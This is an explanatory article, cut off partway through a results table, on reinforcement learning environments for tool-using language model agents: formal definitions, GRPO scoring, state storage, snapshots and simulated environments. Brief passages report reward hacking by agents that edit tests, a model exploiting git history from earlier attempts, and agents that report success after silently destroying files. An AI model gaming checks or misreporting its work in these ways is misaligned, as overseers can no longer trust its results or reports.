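# Stateful reinforcement learning environments for tool-using language model agents

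## What counts as an environment when the agent is a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the program to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on is the environment. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent. It is less obvious what counts as the environment for a large language model, which by itself can only produce text.

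A language model acts through tool calls. It writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a booking tool with a flight number and a passenger, and ordinary software executes the request and returns the result. An environment is stateful when it keeps the effects of those calls, so a file the agent deletes in its third action is still missing in its tenth. AI companies now train models in many such environments, including file systems, company databases and copies of office software.

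### The formal definition

RL researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a common software interface for environments, defines a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ). In the table, Δ before a set means a probability distribution over that set.

| Symbol | What it is | For an agent that edits files | For an agent that books flights |
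|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | everything the disk could contain | everything the airline's database could contain |
| A | the actions | read a file, write a file, run a program | search, book, cancel |
| T: S × A → ΔS | the transitions | a write replaces the old contents | a booking adds a reservation and removes a free seat |
| Ω | the possible observations | file contents, program output, error messages | search results, confirmation codes |
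| O: S → ΔΩ | the rule that turns a state into an observation | the agent sees one file, not the disk | the agent sees one route, not the database |
| R: S × A × S → ℝ | the reward | 1 if the tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 | 1 if the right reservation exists at the end, otherwise 0 |
| μ ∈ ΔS | the distribution of starting states | the files as they stood before the work began | the reservations as they stood before the customer wrote in |

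"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. For example, the cancel tool treats a reservation the same way regardless of how it got into the database. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations instead of the state itself, so it has to choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call that record the history h and define the agent's policy π(a | h) as the probability of each action given the history. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A language model receives the history as text in its context window, or as much of the history as still fits.

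The tuple needs some adjustment for tool calls. Towers and colleagues let the observation depend on the state alone, whereas Li and colleagues let it depend on the action as well. The second definition suits a database better, because the same rows produce different observations for different queries. The reward must also depend on what the user asked for. If a reservation is gone from the database, the agent succeeded if the instruction was to cancel it and failed if the instruction was to change its date. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) adds a set of instructions U to the tuple and defines the reward on an instruction and a state together.

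Practitioners sometimes use "state" for the model's context too. Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, an overview of training methods, defines a joint state made of the visible text and the external facts. That definition is mathematically sound, but there is a good reason to use the word only for the stored facts, because the text can be wrong about them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard illustration. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked, but what matters to the passenger is whether the reservation exists in the database.

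### Environment, task, harness and verifier

The environment, task, verifier and harness are worth keeping separate. The environment is everything that determines what the agent's actions do and what the agent sees in return: the stored state, the tools and the rules that connect them. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a verifier. The verifier is the program or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded and so sets the reward. The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It sets the system prompt (the standing instructions), the format of the model's actions, how much history the model sees and when the run stops.

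Classical RL, as described in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, instead counts everything outside the agent as environment, including the source of rewards. Sutton and Barto justify this in *Reinforcement Learning* on the grounds that the agent cannot arbitrarily change how its reward is computed. When the agent is a language model that can run shell commands, the builder has to enforce that restriction, because an agent that can edit the tests can collect reward without doing the work (reward hacking).

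People who build environments professionally tend to treat the task as separate from the environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, define the environment as the available actions and the context that determines their effects, and the task as a prompt and a grader. They add that the boundary is fuzzy and that vendors often build and sell the two together.

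The meaning of "environment" has changed even within a single software library. In late 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub of environments, described an environment as a dataset of task inputs, a harness and a reward function. Its 2026 documentation defines an environment as a "taskset" combined with a harness. A later revision uses the word for the control flow between agents, meaning how many of them work on one task, in what order and how they are judged, and moves the tools into the taskset. Hanchung Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026) uses the broadest definition, which includes the task distribution, harness, verifier, state management and configuration. So a claim that somebody trained a model on 500 environments could mean 500 different applications or 500 exercises in one application, which differ greatly in variety.

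Three cases show where the distinctions do some work.

A language model answering a mathematics question without tools barely has an environment. The model writes an answer, and a checker compares it with the known solution. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a single-step decision process whose only state is the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) instead treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Each transition then appends the chosen token, and the model can see the whole state. Both versions have an instruction and a verifier, but the model has nothing outside the text to change or find out about.

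A coding agent might be given a git repository, a folder of code with its recorded history, in which some tests fail. The state is the contents of the files, which the agent edits. Barber and Denain count the operating system and the tools as environment, and the repository at a particular commit (a saved version) as part of the task. The verifier runs the tests, and in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified it requires that the failing tests now pass and the passing ones still do. Setting up a repository takes little work, so coding environments commonly hold one task each. The distinction between environment and task still exists here but has few practical consequences, which may be why many programmers ignore it.

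The distinction between an environment and a task matters when the environment is a copy of a workplace app. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, such as building a pivot table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw data. The tasks all use the same program functions, but each has its own instruction, starting workbook and verifier. A fault in the program therefore affects every task, while a fault in one verifier affects only the task it checks.

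Rewording the instruction can also make a task much harder, even when the environment stays the same. The data company Turing built a calendar environment in which the agent has a limited view of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the instruction named the calendars by their identifiers and roughly 40% when it described them in ordinary language. The post does not break down the failures, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

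### The reset-and-step interface

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave the interaction between agent and environment a software interface that has changed little since. A call to `reset` draws a starting state and returns the first observation. A call to `step` executes one action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. Gym fixed this interface for the environment and left the design of the agent open. It also called each of its tasks an environment, so the two words have been blurred since at least 2016.

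Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Gym, keeps both calls, and Towers and colleagues map them onto the POMDP. `reset` samples a state from μ and returns an observation of it, while `step` applies T, O and R. Gymnasium also replaced the single end-of-episode flag with separate flags for termination and truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a final state, such as a finished race, and is truncated when time runs out. Algorithms that estimate future reward must distinguish the two because no reward follows termination, but more might have followed if the episode had not been truncated. For a support agent, closing the ticket terminates the episode, while hitting a limit of 50 turns truncates it.

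OpenEnv applies the interface to language models. Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face launched it in October 2025, and Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) set out a first specification with `reset`, `step` and `close`. By June 2026, a committee that included Nvidia and Prime Intellect had taken over coordination, and environments ran as network servers packaged in containers (isolated bundles of software). Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) calls it "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". OpenEnv leaves other libraries to define rewards, whereas in Gym the reward was part of the environment's code.

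Some OpenEnv environments also separate the training system's controls from the agent's. The training system starts and advances episodes with `reset` and `step`, while the agent sees tools described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. This separation seems sensible because an agent with access to `reset` could erase its own mistakes.

### One training step

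Suppose a customer wants her Tuesday flight moved to Thursday. A training step on this task runs as follows.

1. **Reset.** The training system loads the starting database and gives the model the instruction and the tool schema, which lists the available tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. It does this eight times, in eight separate copies.
2. **Rollouts.** The model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts. Because it picks its words partly at random, they differ. In one it checks the fare rules before rebooking, in another it cancels the old flight first and then finds Thursday full.
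3. **Scoring.** The verifier inspects each of the eight final databases and assigns 1 or 0.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm changes the model's weights so that the actions in the better rollouts become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

The copies have to be separate because the agent's actions change the stored facts. If all eight attempts shared one database, the first to take the last Thursday seat would leave none for the others. Running so many copies is also an engineering problem. Wolfe quotes a team that started 512 containers in parallel at every iteration and eventually crashed the software that managed them.

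Many projects update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each result with that prediction. GRPO has no critic. It subtracts the average reward of the group from each rollout's reward, and the difference is the rollout's advantage. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, with a total weight of 1.5 in each direction.

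The original GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G for k successes among G rollouts. For two successes in eight rollouts, this is 0.433.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Advantage of a success / a failure | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
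| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / none | no update |

If none or all of the eight rollouts succeed, every rollout's reward equals the average, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task, with or without the division.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each task gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects that the division favours questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the effect. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update points from the failed rollouts towards the successful ones, and its multiplier is the standard deviation with the division and its square without. A group with one success in eight therefore gets about 66% of the multiplier of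 an evenly split group under GRPO, and about 44% under Dr. GRPO. Neither method is wrong, but a builder who wants the rare successes on hard tasks to count has some reason to keep the division.

Groups in which all rollouts agree are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, the probability that all eight rollouts in a group succeed or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 10% at p = 0.25 and 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. *DAPO* (2025), another variant, keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. Useless rollouts are more wasteful for agents than for mathematics because each may have occupied a container through dozens of tool calls.

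A scoring failure can make good work less likely. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, but the scoring program times out on two of the successful ones and returns 0. Those two then have an advantage of −0.25, so the update discourages them. The Agentic AI Foundation's post describes a fault of this kind in a project that trained a model to paint with code. The project's developer changed the scorer to return no value when it failed, and left those attempts out of the group.

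Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers, who are Chinese, went back from GRPO to PPO for long tasks. Their harness summarises the history when it grows too long, which splits a rollout into several pieces. Different rollouts of the same task then yield different numbers of pieces, of very different lengths. This made it awkward to compare them as a group, as GRPO does, whereas PPO's critic can judge each rollout separately.

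The same environments can also serve supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate recorded rollouts, usually successful ones. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO as one formula with different coefficients. SFT gives every recorded token a weight of 1. GRPO uses rollouts from the current model, with weights that depend on the advantage and can be negative. SFT can therefore learn from one good example, but it cannot push the model away from a bad one. RL needs several attempts that differ in quality and a verifier that scores them differently.

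### How AI companies use environments, and what they pay

Most of this trade is private, so the interviews Barber and Denain published in early 2026 are unusually useful. They heard from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI developers and the leading labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. The respondents are anonymous and several sell environments, so the prices are what people in the market say they have seen, not a sample of contracts.

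Labs mainly used environments for RL. One employee of a start-up estimated that requests for RL outnumbered those for benchmarks (fixed tests of a model's ability) by 10 or 20 to one. Labs also collect successful rollouts for SFT, and a founder thought that labs behind the frontier lean towards this because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Sellers often do not know how labs use their environments. Demand started with mathematics and code, and the interviewees now saw strong growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

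| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract, per quarter | often six to seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | roughly 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Total spending on environments is large but still small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that a lab spends around $2,400 on computation for each task it trains on. At that rate, a $500 task with a faulty verifier wastes computation worth almost five times the task's price.

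Some environments are available for free. Prime Intellect, for example, offers about 365,000 tasks through one open interface, including about 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in search and 28,600 in the command-line terminal.

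## State: how tool calls change files and records

An environment is stateful if the same call can return a different result because of what the agent did earlier. The table applies this test to six cases.

| Environment | Repeated call | Can the agent's earlier actions change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | multiply 17 by 23 | No |
| Fixed search index | search for "copper prices" | No |
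| File system | list a folder | Yes, if the agent has added, moved or deleted a file |
| Shopping database | check how many lamps are in stock | Yes, if the agent has ordered one |
| Notes file the agent writes for itself | read the notes | Yes, if the agent has edited them |
| Live website | load a page | Yes for a shopping basket, no for a weather forecast |

The weather forecast is not stateful in this sense, even though it changes every hour, because the agent does not cause the changes. Other people and processes can also change a stateful environment, but that is a separate complication.

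NVIDIA's *Stateful Environment*, a tutorial for its training software, builds about the smallest possible stateful environment, which stores one number. The training system sets the number to 3, and the agent calls a tool that adds 2. A later call that reads the number returns 5 instead of 3.

The notes file counts as state because it is stored outside the model's context. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents work through a single shell tool. When the message history has to be cut, the environment prompts the agent to write a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes. After checking that the agent changed the file, the environment replaces the history with the standing instructions and the file's path. The agent must then open the file to read its notes. In the follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), one shell command can change both the task's files and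 the notes.

Most of the tool collections in one large inventory fail the test. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, reconstructed 804 environments from records of real tool calls and sorted them by how much stored state they need:

- **Operation environments** have at least one tool that creates, modifies or deletes something, so they need a working database. There are 181 of them, or 22.5%.
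- **State-query environments** have tools that read stored facts, such as the files in a Google Drive folder, but cannot change them. A fixed snapshot is enough.
- **Stateless environments** offer tools such as web search. Recorded results can stand in for the live service.

A state-query environment fails the test even though it contains plenty of data, because the same query always returns the same answer. The 22.5% probably understates how much agent work involves state, because Dong and colleagues excluded general shell commands from the coding records they used.

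### A worked example: moving invoices

Suppose an agent must move the invoices from /inbox to /archive and change nothing else. It has three tools. `list` returns the names of the files in a folder, `read` returns a file's text, and `move` moves a file and returns "ok". If the destination already has a file of the same name, `move` replaces it without warning, as the Unix command `mv` normally does. The agent does not see the years in brackets, which are for the reader.

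| Call | /inbox afterwards | /archive afterwards | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | invoice-acme.txt (2026), invoice-bolt.txt, scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2025) | the instruction |
| 1. list /inbox | invoice-acme.txt (2026), invoice-bolt.txt, scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2025) | invoice-acme.txt, invoice-bolt.txt, scan.txt |
| 2. read /inbox/scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2026), invoice-bolt.txt, scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2025) | a lunch menu |
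| 3. move invoice-acme.txt to /archive | invoice-bolt.txt, scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2026) | ok |
| 4. move invoice-bolt.txt to /archive | scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2026), invoice-bolt.txt | ok |
| 5. list /archive | scan.txt | invoice-acme.txt (2026), invoice-bolt.txt | invoice-acme.txt, invoice-bolt.txt |

The third call destroyed the 2025 invoice, which the agent should have left alone. If /archive had been empty at the start, the agent would have received the same five replies, so it cannot tell from them that it overwrote a file. Reading the Acme file afterwards would not help, because the file now contains the 2026 invoice. The agent will probably report success, and a verifier that compared only file names would pass the run.

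Listing /archive before the first move would have prevented the loss. A `move` tool that did not allow existing files to be replaced would also have prevented it, by changing the transition. If `move` still replaced the file but returned "ok, replaced 1 file", only the observation would be different. The old invoice would still be gone, but the message would show the agent that there was something to repair. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) makes this second type of change to a simulated file system whose tools often return little or nothing, adding confirmations and information about paths.

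Silent damage also happens outside training. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that recorded its reaction. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People post such reports because something went wrong, so the figures do not measure how often agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. With this file system, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. This supports giving agents richer observations, although the ability to undo also helped.

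Agents can lose track of the state even when they have all the facts, unlike the agent in the invoice example. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which a background job locks and unlocks files. The job reports which file it has switched but not whether the file is now locked, which the agent can always work out from the history. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command.

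The same experiments show that outdated notes can mislead the model. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then let the background job lock it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when its old notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it made the mistake in 21 cases. An agent that keeps a notes file therefore has to check it against later events.

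### Where the state is stored

The simplest store is an object in a program's memory. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark of tool use whose multi-turn tasks include a simulated file system, with files that exist only as data inside the program. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a similar design, a table that maps each path to a file's contents and details such as its size. Writing to a path already in such a table silently replaces the old entry unless the programmer adds a check.

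In-memory objects are quick to create and copy, but they support only the behaviour programmed into them. For example, BFCL's `mv` accepts a plain file or directory name as its destination but rejects a path, which the real command accepts.

Shops, airlines and accounting systems usually store their state in relational databases, which hold linked tables of records. The database can enforce rules itself, for example by rejecting an order from a customer who does not exist. *BIRD-RL* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in databases to repair faulty SQL, the language used to read and change them. Some of the agents' actions add or delete rows, and others change the structure of the tables.

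The most complete store is a container with its own disk and running programs. An agent that operates a desktop may have a half-completed form open in a browser that is not saved in any file. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts processes, memory, communication between programs and the contents of the screen as part of the workspace. But at 4 GB per container, 256 parallel rollouts need 1 TB of memory.

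Many office tasks need more than one data store. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) generated 8,172 tool servers with 64,755 tools and divided the state the tools act on into database state and workspace state. A tool can use either or both. For instance, exporting unpaid invoices to a spreadsheet reads the database and writes to the workspace. The split is useful because a builder can check a database by comparing records before and after a call, and a workspace by comparing files.

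### What training requires of the state

A training environment has to return to the same starting state many times, often in several copies at once, unlike an ordinary application, which has a single history and rarely needs to be reset.

Every rollout must begin from the task's starting state. In NVIDIA's counter environment, the reset function should overwrite the old number, but the version in NVIDIA's code repository sets the number only if none exists yet, which the tutorial warns against. In a task where the agent must add 2 to a counter that starts at 3, a correct rollout ends at 5. If the software then reuses the session identifier, the next rollout starts at 5 instead of 3. An agent that correctly adds 2 reaches 7 and receives no reward, while an agent that adds nothing stays at 5 and receives full reward, which trains the model to skip the work.

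Resetting large databases takes time and disk traffic. Qu and colleagues keep a pool of copies and restore one only if a rollout has modified it, which happened in 9.25% of their rollouts. Using a new container for every rollout meant reading and writing 2.94 TiB of data during training. The pool reduced this to 236 GiB, but needed another 69 GiB in advance.

Rollouts must be isolated, so that each sees all of its own changes and none from other rollouts. If two calls from one rollout reach different copies of a database, a record the agent adds in the first call will be missing in the second. Qu and colleagues prevent this by tying each rollout to one copy until the rollout ends. If changes leak between rollouts, an agent may fail because of another's mistake or benefit from another's work. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by examining the git history from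 earlier attempts.

Rollouts can sometimes be isolated without separate machines. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) gives each rollout its own folder, which keeps workbooks apart but would not contain an agent that can run arbitrary code. Mao and colleagues share the tool software between rollouts but give each one a copy-on-write database, which shares the original's data and stores only what the rollout changes. For 1,000 tasks, this reduced the upload to the agents' sandboxes from 773.5 to 34.8 MiB.

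**Reproducibility.** The same calls from the same starting state should have the same effects, but clocks, background programs and network delays can change them. Suppose the model solves a task every time, but the environment randomly fails 2% of correct rollouts. In a group of eight, the probability of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Eight equal rewards would have produced no update, but a false failure makes training push the model away from a correct rollout. If exactly one of the eight fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65.

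Computing power can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. Dong and colleagues guard against unreliable tasks by rerunning each recorded sequence of tool calls from the starting state and discarding the task if any check fails.

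A snapshot saves the state in the middle of a rollout so that new attempts can start there. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.9. An attempt from start to finish succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent can return to the last good state and retry a failed step up to three times, the probability rises to over 99%, assuming the attempts are independent.

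Mao and colleagues collected SFT data in this way and compared the method with retrying whole tasks. With three retries, the model trained on the snapshot data scored 1.85 and 2.17 points higher on two benchmarks of long workflows and about the same on a third. Because both methods supplied the same number of accepted rollouts, the modest gain comes from better examples.

Saving files is not always enough, because running programs also keep state in memory. Docker, the usual container software, cannot clone a running container, according to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026). Stopping the container, saving it and restarting it loses whatever was in memory. Replaying the earlier calls is slow and may give different results. *TimeTravelContainer* instead copies the running container with its programs, and the copies share memory until one of them changes something. This reduced peak memory by up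 to 43%, and reusing saved states and running likely tool calls early helped shorten rollouts by 23%. *DeltaBox* (2026) can start many copies from any saved point in a rollout.

In a stateful environment, a tool call's stored result cannot be reused every time the call is repeated, because earlier calls may have changed the files or records it reads. For example, listing /archive gives different results before and after a file is moved into it. Huang and colleagues reuse a result only if the call, the task, the starting workspace and every earlier call match.

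A snapshot must also match the model's context. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, saves the text history together with the files and running programs. If it restored only the text, the history might record that the agent had archived an invoice that was back in /inbox. Restoring a local snapshot cannot undo what the agent did through an outside service, such as sending an email. *Planarian* (2026) counts the state of remote services as part of an agent's environment, but Belayer's guarantee does not cover remote services that the agent can change.

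### What an agent can learn only where its actions have effects

Checking the current state before writing is useful only if the write can do damage. In a stateless environment, the check only takes extra time, so training there gives the agent no reason to list /archive first. A harness can require the check instead. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects changes to an existing file unless the agent has read all of it, and also rejects them if something else has changed the file since that read. This protects the file, but the agent may not check when it later works in a harness without the rule.

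Agents can learn to order some tool calls without a stateful environment. For example, a search of a fixed index may return an identifier that the next call needs, which Dong and colleagues call a data dependency. In a state dependency, one call changes an object and the next reads or changes the same object, as when an agent creates a folder and then moves a file into it. In a retry dependency, a call fails and a different tool then succeeds. Of the links Dong and colleagues found between calls, 69% were data dependencies, 25% were state dependencies and 6% were retry dependencies. They compared only neighbouring calls, so these figures omit cases where an early write matters ten calls later.

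The two types of dependency can occur together. An exercise in *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) asks the agent to list a folder in BFCL's file system and create a file whose name contains the first visible entry. The agent has to list the folder to learn that entry, and creating the file changes what the same listing call would return.

Mistakes are harder to repair in a stateful environment because a failed plan may already have changed files or records. A wrong multiplication doesn't affect the next one, but after moving a file to the wrong place, an agent has to find out where the file is before correcting the mistake. In a BFCL case from *SEAL* (2026), an untrained model tried to move a notes file to a path inside an archive folder, received an error from `mv` and failed the task. After training, the model completed the same task, which required keeping track of the current folder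 and working within the limits of `mv`. The paper's examples were selected from tasks that only the trained model solved, so this case illustrates the skill but doesn't show how often training produces it.

Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages, the last of which was RL in a live database. Without that stage, the model's success rate fell from 45.33% to 36.00% on data-management problems, but by less than half a percentage point on problems that mostly involved reading data. This is consistent with the idea that practice in a stateful environment teaches something specific to changing data, but the evidence is thin. The percentages imply only 75 data-management problems, so the difference is seven problems. The last stage also added training and interaction of every sort, and fewer than a tenth of its rollouts changed the database.

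### Why credit for an early write is hard to assign

In the invoice task, the decisive mistake comes in the third call, but the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. If two of eight rollouts look in /archive first and succeed while six overwrite the old invoice, every call in the six failures receives an advantage of −0.58 (or −0.25 without the division by the standard deviation), including the correct move of the Bolt invoice. Over many groups, the advantages of harmless calls roughly cancel out because those calls also occur in successes, while the look in /archive is reinforced. Longer tasks need more rollouts for this to happen.

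PPO also trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic normally receives the same history as the agent, which shows only "ok" as the result of the overwrite, so it usually can't detect the mistake when it happens. At best, it can learn that moving files without checking first tends to lead to a low reward.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well critics judge individual actions. They tried several next actions from points in the middle of rollouts, and continued the rollout several times after each action to estimate its true value. The critic's ranking of the actions was fairly good near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end. They then also trained the critic to predict the probability of eventual success, and relied on that prediction only as far as it had proved accurate. This improved success rates by up to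 4.1 percentage points. A good ranking is most needed for early writes, but the tests of the critic, which used a simulated household and a simulated shop, did not examine writes separately.

Snapshots allow a more direct comparison. Mao and colleagues divide a long task into small parts that a program can check separately. At each part they restore the same state and history for a group of attempts, score only that part, and continue from one that passed. They compared this with ordinary GRPO over the whole rollout, using τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service:

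| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.73% | 64.04% |
| SFT, then RL with credit for the whole rollout | 56.56% | 63.20% |
| SFT, then RL with credit for each part | 62.25% | 67.63% |

Both models did better than with SFT alone when credit was assigned to each part of the rollout, but worse when it was assigned to the rollout as a whole. On BFCL, the two methods scored almost the same for the smaller model, so the advantage of assigning credit by part depends on the benchmark.

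The method also needs a check that detects damage when it happens. If the check for the Acme invoice only confirms that the file is in /archive, the overwrite passes, and training reinforces it.

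## Who computes the consequences: programs, real services or another language model

Something has to work out what each tool call does. In the invoice task, a program did this. When the agent called `move`, the program replaced the old file, and the next listing showed the change. The training system could instead have sent the call to the real service, in this case the company's document store, or used a language model to write a plausible reply.

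In a code-backed environment, ordinary programs compute each transition from stored data. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a messaging app with a tool that marks a message as read. The tool looks up the message, returns an error if the message doesn't exist, and otherwise changes its status from "unread" to "read". Any later call that looks at the message finds the new status. In a model-simulated environment, the message may not be stored anywhere. A language model receives the same call, usually with the earlier calls and results, and writes what the tool might have returned.

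Song and colleagues compare the three sources on five properties:

| Property | Real service | Language model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to produce in large numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Coherent from one call to the next | partly | no | yes |
| Builder can change the rules | no | yes | yes |
| Reproducible over time | partly | no | yes |
| Builder can inspect the workings | yes | no | yes |

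They build code-backed environments themselves, so the perfect score for programs calls for some caution. The score holds only if the program is correct. The table also leaves out cost, speed and whether the environment behaves like the real system, which a real service does by definition.

RL can put a heavy load on a real service. One training run in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started 1,024 rollouts at each of up to 96 steps, with up to 20 turns per rollout, which allows almost 2 million tool calls. *GTM* (2025), which presents a language model that imitates tools, cites the delays and per-call charges of outside services. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that network delays can destabilise training. Real services also rarely offer a reset. For an agent to practise cancelling the same booking 16 times,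 the airline would have to restore it 15 times. Many services also have no public interface for programs.

### How the Agent World Model pipeline builds an environment

Agent World Model (AWM), the pipeline that Wang and colleagues built, has GPT-5 write code-backed environments in seven stages:

| Stage | What GPT-5 writes | Cost per 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | a description of an app that stores records, such as an online shop | $0.43 |
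| Tasks | ten requests that a user of the app might make | $0.56 |
| Database schema | the tables those tasks need, and the links between them | $3.59 |
| Sample data | rows that make each task possible, such as a product in stock | $13.75 |
| Tool schema | the name, arguments and reply format of each tool | $23.74 |
| Tool code | about 2,000 lines of Python that run the tools on the database | $12.81 |
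| Verification code | for each task, a function that compares the database before and after | $2.21 |
| Total | | $57.09 |

The scenarios start from the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 proposes more, and filters remove near-duplicates and apps that mostly publish content, such as news sites. Some environments are named after real products, including Gmail and Jira, but GPT-5 writes them without consulting the products' documentation, so they may behave differently from the real products. All tasks assume that the user has already logged in, and none requires clicking through a page.

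The tasks come before the database so that it can contain what they need. Song and colleagues' pipeline works in the opposite order, writing the rules and tools first, then a starting state, and then tasks that fit that state. Xu and colleagues start from documentation that a search agent finds online, which ties their environments more closely to existing services.

The AWM pipeline runs each component after writing it. If the component fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of components worked on the first attempt. The pipeline accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables or rows fail. If all attempts fail, it keeps the best one. This procedure catches code that crashes, but not a tool that runs without errors and changes the wrong record.

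The full collection has 1,000 environments, 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The cost is about 6 cents per task, whereas the buyers and sellers Barber and Denain interviewed mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000. The products differ, though, and an average AWM environment has 129 rows in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table, far fewer than a working business would have.

A language model simulator costs less to set up but needs a model call for every tool call. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for GPT-5 to judge up to 1,024 rollouts, and a strong agent averaged 8.5 steps per task. If writing a tool result costs as much as judging a rollout, simulation would cost about $15 per training step, or roughly $1,500 over 96 training steps. Generating the 526 environments they used for training cost about $300, and these can be reused in any number of later runs.

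### Code-backed and simulated training compared

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with GRPO in the AWM environments. They then trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 writing the tool results. They also tested two models trained with EnvScaler. The benchmarks were BFCLv3, τ²-Bench and MCP-Universe. In MCP-Universe, agents work with real servers on tasks such as navigation and financial analysis. All scores are percentages, and 4B means 4 billion parameters.

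| Model | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none | 54.92 | 15.83 | 6.15 |
| 4B | GPT-5 simulator | 55.52 | 13.67 | 6.15 |
| 4B | EnvScaler | 54.06 | 28.96 | 4.47 |
| 4B | AWM | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| 8B | none | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
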